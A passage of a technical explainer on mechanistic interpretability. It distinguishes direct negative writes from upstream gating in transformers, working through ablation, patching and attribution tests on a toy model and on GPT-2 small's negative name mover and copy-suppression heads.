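# Direct negative writes and upstream gating: two forms of suppression in transformers, and how to tell them apart

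## Two ways one part of a transformer can suppress another

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain those scores by what the separate parts of the trained network do, have repeatedly found parts that lower the effect of other parts. This suppression takes two forms. In a direct negative write, the suppressed part still produces its usual output, and the suppressing part adds a vector that cancels it. In upstream gating, the suppressing part changes the input to the other part, which then produces little or no output. Both forms can lead to the same final scores.

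### The residual stream, heads and neurons

At each token position, the network carries a running vector called the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a learned vector for the token and its place in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of this embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it and writes to the stream by adding its result back. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. A component is any part of the network whose addition we can separate from the rest, such as an attention head or a single neuron.

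After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. A dot product is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. The results are the logits, the raw scores, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Write u for the vector that belongs to some token, and c₀, c₁, …, cₙ for the embedding and the outputs of the components:

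logit = u·(c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ) = u·c₀ + u·c₁ + … + u·cₙ

So every component has its own share of every logit. But the network divides the stream by a measure of its size before each layer and before the final step, so a component that writes a very long vector in any direction shrinks the shares of all the others. The usual remedy is to hold the divisor at its value from the actual run, so that the shares again add up exactly to the logit, up to a constant.

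An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one, and it has two parts that one can study separately. The QK circuit (for query and key) sets where the head attends. It computes a score for the current position paired with each position up to that point, and a softmax turns the scores into weights a₁, …, aₙ, which are positive and sum to one. The OV circuit (for output and value) sets what the head writes when it attends there:

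head output = a₁ W x₁ + a₂ W x₂ + … + aₙ W xₙ

Here xⱼ is the stream at position j and W is a fixed matrix. With the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream; the nonlinearity comes from the softmax. Because the weights sum to one, a vector that lowers one position's score shifts attention to the others. Another component can therefore turn an ordinary head away from a token but cannot switch the head off. The head comes closest to being off when it attends to a token that carries little information. Some newer models multiply the head's output by a sigmoid of the current stream, that is, by numbers between zero and one, which can silence the head without changing where it attends. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) gives the formula, and *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that production models already use this design.

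The rest of each layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of neurons. In the notation of Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v, and writes

neuron output = σ(k·x) v

The activation function σ works as a soft threshold. Its value is close to zero when k·x is negative and close to k·x when k·x is large. The input therefore controls how much of v the neuron writes but doesn't change the line along which v lies.

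Most current models use a gated version with two input vectors. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe SwiGLU, the variant in the Llama and OLMo models. Its activation is Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x), where Swish is another soft threshold. The second factor can have either sign, so the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Its output weights alone are therefore not enough to label it a suppressor.

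### Definitions

The suppressor is the component that shrinks the effect of another component, the target. Without the suppressor, the target would read the stream x and write t = f(x), where f is the function it computes. The suppressor's write is s, and u is the vector of the token whose score is at issue.

In a direct negative write, the final stream contains

x + t + s, with u·t > 0 and u·s < 0

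The target's full contribution to the logit, u·t, remains, and the suppressor adds a negative contribution, u·s. Together they add u·t + u·s, which can range from slightly less than u·t to well below zero.

In upstream gating, s enters the stream before the target reads it, and the target writes

f(x + s) ≈ 0 in place of f(x)

In a neuron, s does this by making k·s negative enough to bring k·x + k·s below the threshold. In an attention head, s changes the query or the keys so that the head puts less weight on some position and no longer copies from it.

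Both kinds of suppressor add a vector s to the stream, because adding vectors is all a transformer component can do. In a gating suppressor, s points against the target's key. The two forms differ in which component reads s and whether a nonlinearity stands between that reader and the effect. The unembedding, the last step that turns the stream into logits, is linear once the divisor is fixed, so removing s there raises the logit by the size of u·s, whatever the target is doing. When the target itself reads s, an activation function or a softmax comes in between, and the effect of s is f(x + s) − f(x), which depends on x. For example, a small s can turn off a neuron just above its threshold, but even a large s does nothing to one already far below it.

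A single vector can do both. If s points partly against u and partly against k, the suppressor gates the target and also lowers the logit directly. The sensible question is then how much of the drop comes from each effect.

A negative write can also act on components other than the unembedding. A later head or neuron may read x + t + s, where s has already cancelled t. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in what they call memory management. Some neurons and heads appear to clear parts of the stream by reading what is there and writing out its negative. Gerstner and Schütze looked for such neurons in the weights of 12 models by comparing each neuron's input and output vectors. They call a neuron whose output points against its input a depletion neuron. In all 12 models, the median neuron leans towards reinforcing its input in the early and middle layers and towards depleting it in the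 last ones. This is evidence of what the neurons can do, but it is only weak evidence of whether a given neuron acts against a given target on a given prompt.

We can rule out upstream gating if the suspected suppressor runs in parallel with its target or after it, because the target has to read what the suppressor wrote. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot gate each other, and within a single forward pass a component in layer 10 cannot gate one in layer 9. Direct negative writes can suppress a target's contribution regardless of which component runs first.

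*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) shows how far gating can go without any visible subtraction at the output. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the median neuron is active at only 7.6% of positions, against 48% in a copy with random weights. Tuomi traced this to one direction in the stream that stays nearly constant across ordinary prose and points against the key vectors of most neurons. Removing the stream's component along that direction at layer 10 raised the share of strongly active neurons about ninefold, from roughly 1% to nearly 10%. Removing an equally long component along a random direction raised it by 0.15 percentage points. Yet the direction lines up only weakly with the output vector of any single token (the highest cosine is about 0.15), so a researcher who measured only its push on the logits would have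 missed it. This case is unusual because the direction constantly suppresses whole layers and nearly every earlier component contributes a little to it. The mechanism is still the one in the formula, in which a vector in the stream keeps neurons below their threshold and therefore inactive.

### Interventions

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative, running the rest of the network as usual and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only what varies across those prompts, so the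 choice of prompts determines what the ablation tests.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher stores the activations. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks.

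The direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising, which copies activations from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not, from noising, which does the reverse. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary, and the two often disagree. For example, when an output requires two inputs at once, restoring only one does not bring the output back, but corrupting either one removes it. A gated target has this structure because it fires only when its trigger is present and its suppressor is absent.

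Path patching restricts a change to chosen routes, whereas ordinary patching lets it spread through everything downstream. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, first record all activations on the original prompt and on an altered one. They then rerun the original with one head, the sender, set to its value from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, and record what the receiver would have computed. In a final run, they change only the receiver, setting it to that recorded value. Any effect in this run comes from the sender's influence on the receiver by routes that bypass all other heads. Their procedure recomputes the MLPs along these routes, so if a head lowers a score by gating a later neuron, this version of the method counts that influence as direct. Separating the two forms of suppression requires freezing the MLPs as well.

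Direct logit attribution needs only the normal run. It takes a component's output c, holds the divisor fixed, and computes u·c, the component's own share of the logit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) relate this to causal inference. Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect, which is its effect on the output while all other components stay fixed. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes how the other components respond. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts that call for a fact, McGrath and colleagues mostly found that ablation gave the smaller figure, because later layers made up for part of the loss. One would expect it to give the larger figure, since ablation also breaks whatever depended on the component.

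A component that suppresses by direct negative write has a negative direct effect on the logit, while one that suppresses purely by gating has a direct effect near zero and a total effect that runs through the target. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a general version of this ambiguity. Ordinary patching gives the same result whether a component acts on the output through a second component, or acts on it directly while the second component reads its signal and cancels part of it. Path patching distinguishes the two cases because the first component connects directly to the output only in the latter.

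### A task that contains both

Much of the evidence on suppression comes from one small task, which Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that is not the subject of the last clause, in this case "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. For mean ablation and path patching, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name that identifies the answer.

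Their main metric is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, though its average probability is only 49%.

The logit difference suits the study of suppression because it is close to linear in the residual stream, so the direct share of a component with output c is (u_Mary − u_John)·c, and because components that raise both names equally don't affect it. But it changes by the same amount whether a component lowers the "John" logit by one unit or raises the "Mary" logit by one unit. Heimersheim and Nanda, who trust the logit difference more than any other metric, still advise checking the individual logits.

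Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads that contains both kinds of suppressor. Negative name mover heads make direct negative writes against the correct name. S-inhibition heads do upstream gating by changing the queries of the heads that copy names to the output, so that those heads attend less to "John".

### Opposed tendencies

A low score for an output does not show whether a model has opposed tendencies, with some components favouring the output and others working against it. If the cause is a direct negative write, both pushes are present and measurable on the same prompt, so the opposition is real in that run. With upstream gating, only the suppressor is active. The tendency still exists in the weights, and it returns on any prompt where the trigger is present and the suppressor is inactive. The model may also never have had the tendency, and adding up contributions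 to the logits cannot distinguish that case from gating.

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic text with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of preferred continuations relative to rejected ones. The model's toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The neurons whose value vectors promote toxic words had hardly changed, but they were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the region where they fire. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven of these neurons by ten, the score rose back to 0.458.

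Gating explains only part of the drop in toxicity after DPO. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models from before DPO training and set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-training activations. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Some neurons that had written toxicity wrote less of it, and some that had written against toxicity wrote more, so the trained models contained both forms of suppression. The reactivation experiment still shows that the capacity for toxicity survived in GPT-2 medium. But a tenfold increase is a strong intervention, and DPO may have suppressed the toxicity through a different mechanism from the one the experiment used to restore it.

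In a direct negative write, one vector opposes another, which does not imply that the model has rival aims. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies one of GPT-2 small's negative heads on ordinary web text. The head mostly lowers the scores of words that earlier components have copied from the context with too much confidence. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". Across the whole text, the model predicts better with the head than without it.

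## A worked example: the same silent output from two causes

We can work through a small model by hand to see what each test returns for each form of suppression. The model has one output, one target and one suppressor. The target has activation T, which it adds to the output. The suppressor has activation s, which is 1 in the normal run and 0 under ablation.

In the direct case, T stays at 4 and the suppressor writes −4s:

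output = 4 − 4s

In the gated case, the suppressor writes nothing along the output. It lowers the target's input instead, and the target applies ReLU, an activation function that passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

output = T = ReLU(4 − 6s)

At s = 1, the direct output is 4 − 4 = 0 and the gated output is ReLU(−2) = 0. At s = 0, both outputs are 4. Comparing the outputs with the suppressor on and off therefore can't distinguish the two mechanisms. The gate has strength 6, more than the 4 it needs, so the target's input ends up 2 below the threshold. That margin doesn't change the output, but it affects the gradient.

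### The tests, one at a time

Direct attribution gives the target +4 and the suppressor −4 in the direct case. In the gated case it gives both 0, the same contribution as if neither component were in the model.

Ablating the suppressor sets s to 0 and lets the target respond. The output rises from 0 to 4 in both cases.

Ablating the target removes its write. In the direct case, this leaves only the suppressor's −4, so the output drops by 4. In the gated case, the target was writing nothing, so the output doesn't change.

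A researcher can also ablate the suppressor while freezing the target T at its value from the normal run. In the direct case, T is frozen at 4 and the suppressor's −4 disappears, so the output changes by +4. In the gated case, T is frozen at 0, so removing the suppressor can't affect the output through T, and the output doesn't change.

The opposite intervention removes only the path from the suppressor to the target. The target computes its activation as if s were 0, but anything the suppressor writes to the output remains. In the direct case, no such path exists, so the output doesn't change. In the gated case, the target computes ReLU(4) = 4, and the output rises by 4.

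Exact ablation takes one run per component, which adds up to a lot of compute in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which multiplies the planned change in an activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, taken at its current value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once. Removing the suppressor changes s by −1. In the direct case the slope is −4, so the estimate is +4, which is correct. In the gated case the target's input is −2, where ReLU is flat, so the slope and the estimate are both 0, although the true change is +4.

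The interaction score combines four runs:

score = output with both on − output with the target off − output with the suppressor off + output with both off

In the direct case this is 0 − (−4) − 4 + 0 = 0. In the gated case it is 0 − 0 − 4 + 0 = −4.

| Test | Direct negative write | Upstream gating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution of the target | +4 | 0 |
| Direct attribution of the suppressor | −4 | 0 |
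| Ablate the suppressor | +4 | +4 |
| Ablate the target | −4 | 0 |
| Ablate the suppressor, target frozen | +4 | 0 |
| Remove only the suppressor-to-target path | 0 | +4 |
| Gradient estimate of removing the suppressor | +4 | 0 |
| Interaction score | 0 | −4 |

### Telling the two forms apart

Full ablation of the suppressor gives +4 in both cases, so it detects the suppression but doesn't show which kind it is. The zeros in the gated column don't prove gating, because a component with no role in the task also has zero attribution and a zero gradient. Supporting a claim of gating requires either a nonzero result from full ablation together with a zero from the frozen run, or a nonzero result from the path test.

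Freezing works because the frozen run shows only the suppressor's direct effect. Subtracting its result from the full-ablation result gives the effect that went through the target: 4 − 4 = 0 in the direct case and 4 − 0 = 4 in the gated one. A researcher who doesn't know the target can freeze every other component in the network instead. This also isolates the direct effect but doesn't identify which component the suppressor was gating. *Successor Heads* (2023) applies the same division to attention heads that continue ordered sequences. Its separate measurements of direct, indirect and total effects suggest that such a head acts on this task mostly by writing directly to the output.

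To see why the interaction score separates the two cases, let m be 1 when the target is present and 0 when it is ablated. The direct output is 4m − 4s, a sum with one term per component. The gated output is m × ReLU(4 − 6s), a product. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score of this form is zero whenever the effects of the two changes add. For a product it is generally not zero, because the target's contribution depends on the suppressor. The gated target contributes 0 with the suppressor on and 4 with it off, so the score is 0 − 4 = −4.

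In this toy example, the interaction score is also the gap between full and frozen ablation with its sign reversed. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) equates the two quantities in the same way for pairs of components in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In each of the three circuits that contained both an attention head and an MLP, the effect of ablating the pair differed from the sum of the two separate effects by enough to matter.

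The sign convention differs between papers. Many authors take the damage from ablating both components and subtract the damage from ablating each one alone. This gives the same quantity with the opposite sign, so a gate scores +4. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use one convention for a component against the rest of the network and the other for pairs of components.

Freezing the target can distinguish a direct suppressor from a gate in a case where the interaction score cannot. Suppose the suppressor reads its target and writes −T, whatever the value of T. The normal output is 4 − 4 = 0. Ablating the target also removes the suppressor's write, so the output stays at 0 and the interaction score is 0 − 0 − 4 + 0 = −4. A gate would give the same results on both measures. Freezing the target still gives +4, however, and removing the suppressor-to-target path still gives 0.

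GPT-2 small contains this arrangement. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) ablated its name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and its negative name mover heads. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.30, removing the negative heads raised it by 2.27, and removing both raised it by only 0.14. In the sign convention used here, the interaction score is −1.83. The negative heads are in layers 10 and 11 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so no negative head runs before a name mover and gating cannot explain the score. Instead, the negative heads have less to write against once the name movers are gone. A nonzero score is therefore evidence of gating only if the suppressor runs before its target, or if the researcher holds the suppressor at its normal value while ablating the target. Holding the suppressor fixed in the toy returns the target-off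 run to −4 and the score to 0.

### Partial gates and averaged gradients

The gradient fails on the full gate because the target is well below its threshold. A weaker gate leaves the target partly on:

output = ReLU(4 − 3s)

At s = 1 the output is 1, and removing the suppressor raises it to 4, a change of +3. The target's input is positive, so the slope is −3 and the gradient estimate is also +3. Gradients can therefore detect gating as long as the target is still active. However, the estimate alone cannot distinguish gating from a direct write of −3, which would also give +3. To tell them apart, the researcher has to recompute the estimate with the target frozen, which gives 0 for the gate and still gives +3 for the direct write.

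For the full gate, the slope is zero at the point where the model happens to be, but not everywhere. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates the problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, so the gradient at the end gives x no credit for the climb. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the whole route from a baseline to the actual value. In the gated case the slope with respect to s is −6 until s reaches 2/3, where the target shuts off, and 0 from there on. The average from s = 0 to s = 1 is

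−6 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = −4

This is the exact effect of switching the suppressor on, and switching it off gives +4. In practice, one estimates the effect by sampling the slope at a limited number of points. Ten evenly spaced midpoints, seven of them on the steep part, give −4.2, while five midpoints give −3.6.

Another remedy is to include the output's curvature (how fast its slope is changing) in the estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinearities downstream of the component under test. In this example, that nonlinearity is the target's ReLU. But at an input of −2, a ReLU has zero slope and zero curvature, so the corrected estimate is still 0. The paper's error bounds also assume a smooth function, and a ReLU is not smooth at 0.

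Replacing the ReLU with GELU, the smoothed version that GPT-2 uses, meets the assumption, but the estimate is still wrong. The true change on removing the suppressor is then +4.05. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and has a negative slope at −2, so the plain gradient gives −0.51. Adding the curvature term gives −2.46, which is worse. Zhang and Wang also propose splitting the change into several steps and correcting each one. With five steps, this gives +4.02, close to the true change.

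Zhang and Wang also offer a warning sign, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the GELU example the ratio is 3.8, so a researcher who checked it would know to distrust the −0.51. With a ReLU, the estimate is exactly zero and the ratio is undefined. They count such cases as unreliable by convention, but this also flags every component that has no influence.

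### Two gates on one target

None of the tests so far is safe when a second suppressor does the same job. Give the target two gates of strength 6, both on:

output = ReLU(4 − 6s₁ − 6s₂) = ReLU(−8) = 0

Removing either suppressor raises the target's input to −2, and the output stays at 0. Removing both raises the input to 4, and the output rises too. Every test in the table gives 0 for each suppressor alone, including the path test and the interaction score with the target, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly rule out both. Averaging the gradient over s₁ doesn't help while s₂ is on, because the target's input then runs from −2 to −8 and never crosses the threshold.

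Direct writers cannot mask each other in this way. If two suppressors each write −2 against a target that writes +4, removing either one raises the output by 2, whether or not the other is present. Gates mask each other because of the threshold, and the masking decreases as the gates get weaker. With two gates of strength 3, removing one raises the output from 0 to 1, and removing both raises it to 4. Removing either gate alone now has a measurable effect, although the two separate effects add up to only half the effect of removing both.

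Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives the standard example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of components that do the same thing usually add up, so the components remain detectable. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports a result that comes close in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. Ablating two rows of MLP weights separately raised the model's loss by only 0.0218 and 0.0064, but ablating them together had a strongly non-additive effect.

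Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that two components can have the same activation, the same gradient and zero effect on ablation, even though one becomes important once a third component is removed and the other never does. No single-component score that uses only those three measurements can tell them apart. Their method first removes a known set of components, then measures how much the effect of every other component grows. In the toy, removing s₁ leaves an ordinary single gate, and s₂ then gives all the results in the gated column. This takes one extra round of ablations instead of a test of every pair, but the researcher has to know what to remove first, and single-component tests don't reveal s₁ either.

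Applying the interaction score to the two suppressors, with the target left on, reveals the pair. The score is 0 − 0 − 0 + 4 = +4. The positive sign indicates that each suppressor compensates when the other is removed, whereas a gate and its target score negative.

The test can also start with both suppressors off, when the output is 4. Switching on either one brings it down to 0. The target is shut if s₁ or s₂ is on, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding inputs one at a time reveals the members of such an OR arrangement, while removing them one at a time does not. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule and check it on a one-layer toy model, where two heads each write 1 into the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), so the output is 1 if at least one head is on. In a real model, the equivalent experiment is to copy a suppressor's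 activation into a prompt on which the target fires. A positive result shows that the suppressor can shut the target, but doesn't establish that it is needed on the original prompt. Mueller recommends running both adding and removing experiments by default.

Averaging gradients also works if both suppressors, s₁ and s₂, rise from 0 to 1 together. The target's input then reaches zero a third of the way along. Each suppressor has a gradient of −6 for that third and 0 afterwards, so each is assigned −2 and the total is the correct −4. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates the underlying problem using two inputs whose gradients both vanish once their sum exceeds 1. The even split doesn't show that either suppressor alone could have silenced the target.

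### What the toy leaves out

The toy example has no normalisation. In a model that has it, a gating suppressor can affect the output without writing anything along the output direction. Suppose other components contribute 1 unit along the output direction and 3 units in an unrelated direction, and the suppressor writes 6 units along the target's key. If the last step divides by the length of the stream, the output is 1/√46, or 0.15. Removing the suppressor with the target frozen shortens the stream, and the output becomes 1/√10, or 0.32. The frozen test therefore returns +0.17 when it should return 0. Holding the divisor fixed restores the 0. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small while looking for heads that take over when the name movers are removed. Their method's score for ranking the known backup heads above all the others rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is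 chance.

In the toy example, we also know which components to test. In GPT-2 small, we would have to search for them among 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and 36,864 neurons, which form about 680 million. Running the interaction score on every pair is feasible for the heads but not for the neurons, and redundant gates would require testing triples as well. Erramilli shows that far fewer runs can suffice when interactions are rare. In an artificial system of 64 components with 2,016 possible pairs, 64 to 72 runs that each changed many components at once were enough to locate the interacting ones.

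The result also depends on how the researcher divides up the network. Erramilli compiled a small transformer that detects an A followed by a B. A simple sum of effects described the network perfectly when the list of components included the finished detector, but it explained only about half of the variation when the list stopped at the detector's inputs. Interaction accounted for the rest. Attention heads are a further complication because they gate through a softmax.

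Of the details this example leaves out, the replacement value matters most in practice. The toy ablation sets s to 0, but many researchers use mean ablation, which sets s to its mean over a set of reference prompts. If the suppressor is on in nine of every ten reference prompts, the mean is 0.9. The gated target then computes ReLU(4 − 5.4) = 0, so the ablation appears to do nothing. The gate starts to open only when the mean falls below 2/3. In the direct case, the same replacement raises the output by 0.4, which is small but visible. Drawing s from individual reference prompts avoids this discrepancy. One draw in ten has the suppressor off and raises the output by 4, so the average change is +0.4 in both cases.

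Real gates may be especially prone to this error. A nearly constant direction keeps most of Phi-2's neurons below their thresholds, and Tuomi defines that direction as the average of the normalised stream over a body of text. Mean ablation preserves each component's average write, including its share of any constant push that holds the gates shut. Setting the activation to zero would remove that share, but the component may never take that value in normal use. Mueller considers zero a principled choice only for units that are zero by default, such as sparse features trained to represent single patterns.

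Erramilli ran the GPT-2 small experiment with both replacements and found a similar interaction between name movers and negative heads, 1.83 with averages and 1.68 with zeros. This suggests that the choice of replacement matters little for heads that write directly to the output. It is much weaker evidence for a neuron with a hard threshold, because a small difference in the replacement value can decide whether the gate opens.

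## Finding a component that subtracts from the output

To find direct negative writes, a researcher starts at the output and works backwards. They rank components by direct logit attribution, confirm the leading candidates by path patching to the logits alone, check in the weights that each candidate lowers the scores of the tokens it reads, and then test it on ordinary text. The negative name mover heads of GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, are a good example because two groups of researchers studied them closely. The first number is the layer, counted from zero, and the second is the head.

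### Attribution and patching

Any component with a clearly negative share of the logit difference is a candidate, but the ranking can mislead. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. Suppose an early head writes a vector for the middle layers to read, and this vector happens to add 3 to some token's logit. A later head removes the vector after the middle layers have read it. Direct logit attribution then lists a promoter at +3 and a suppressor at −3. The later head does make a direct negative write, but this does not mean that the model has opposed tendencies about that token. Ablating the early head and letting the later one respond shows this, because both contributions disappear and the logit does not change.

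Wang and colleagues applied path patching to each of GPT-2 small's heads in turn, using the three-name sentences as the altered prompts. Replacing any of the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) sharply lowered the logit difference. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 greatly raised it, so both heads had been reducing the right name's lead over the wrong one on the original sentences.

A direct suppressor should pass both tests, because attribution compares a head's write with zero, while patching compares it with the head's write on the other prompt. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference on the original sentence and 3 on the altered one never subtracts anything, but patching it raises the difference, as patching a suppressor would. The head only writes less on the original sentence, as a gated target does. A head that subtracts 2 on both prompts has a negative attribution but no patching effect,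 so its write doesn't depend on the names.

Wang and colleagues let the MLPs respond, so part of the effect could still come from gating a neuron in the last two layers. McDougall and colleagues later separated the paths for head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They measured the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, averaged over the text. Ablating only the head's direct path to the logits raised the loss by 0.0102, while ablating all its indirect paths raised it by 0.0016, so the head acts mostly by writing directly to the output. About half of the 0.0016 increase comes through head 11.10, which suppresses more when 10.7's write is missing from its input.

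### Checking the weights

A head may lower the answer's logit on one set of sentences for reasons specific to those sentences, but its OV circuit shows what it would do to any token it read. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which that name has one of the five highest logits. All three name movers score above 95%. For the negative heads, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix first, so a high score means the head lowers the logit of the name it reads. This negative copy score is 98%, against 12% for an average head.

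McDougall and colleagues extended the check for head 10.7 from names to the whole vocabulary. They computed the matrix

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

where W_E holds the embeddings of all tokens, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer and W_U is the unembedding. Column i lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends only to token i, and the diagonal entry in that column is what it adds to the logit of token i itself. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own entry is among the ten most negative in its column. With about 50,000 tokens, chance would give 0.02%. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "the" and "their".

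The formula includes the first MLP layer because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and later layers identify a token mainly from this MLP's output. Deleting the original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. A check on the raw embeddings would therefore have tested the head on an input it barely uses.

The QK circuit determines when the head attends to a token. McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a residual stream in which earlier layers already predict that token. For the keys, they used the embeddings after the first MLP. The predicted token's own key scored highest in 95.72% of cases. Because the embedding and unembedding are the same matrix, the head might simply match similar vectors. To check this, they repeated the test with the embedding after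 the first MLP as both query and key, and the match was much weaker. This supports the idea that the head attends to earlier occurrences of whatever token the model is about to predict. But the setup is idealised, and they found that real queries depend on more than the unembedding direction.

A weights test can also find suppressors without a task. McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head of GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on the name task. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the OV check into a general search and ran it on six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. They start from a list of token pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and count how often the second token has one of the highest scores in the first token's row. To find heads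 that suppress capitals, they reverse the sign of the row. A head counts as implementing the relation if at least 15% of the pairs pass.

In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores for name copying correlated at 0.95 with what the heads wrote on real prompts. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt. The weights show what a head writes if it attends to a token, but some heads do something else in context.

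The weights are even less conclusive for gated neurons, whose activation can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze point out that even a weakly negative gate input reverses the activation's sign, so the researcher has to check the activation in the actual run.

### Ordinary text and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues had only the name task to go on when they tried to explain the negative heads. They guessed that the heads hedge, lowering the model's confidence so that it loses less when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues studied 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data, and arrived at a more specific account, which they call copy suppression. It has three steps:

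1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends back to that earlier occurrence.
3. The head writes against the token's unembedding vector, which lowers its logit.

The head lowers the second "love" after "All's fair in love and" in this way.

In the name task, the right answer is always a name from earlier in the sentence, and the name movers have just copied it, so a head that suppresses copied tokens will always lower the right answer's score. Copy suppression also explains anti-induction heads, which other researchers had found on repeated sequences of random tokens. These heads lower the score of the token that would continue the repetition. Across GPT-2, Pythia and other small models, the heads that did this strongly also tended to suppress the right name.

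To check that the three steps occur together on real text, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the last. A sample counted as copy suppression if a token from the context was among the ten most confident predictions before the head ran, the head gave that token one of its two highest attention weights, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. All three conditions held in 80% of the samples. To check the OV result separately, they took pairs of positions where the head put more than 10% of its attention on the earlier token. In 78.24% of these pairs, that token was among the ten most suppressed, close to the 84.70% predicted from the weights.

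Next they measured how much of the head's behaviour the account covers by deleting everything else. For each token the head attends to, they kept only the part of its write that lies along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if it was negative. They also replaced the head's writes from all source tokens with averages, except for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They compared the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. The score is

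effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's whole direct effect ablated)

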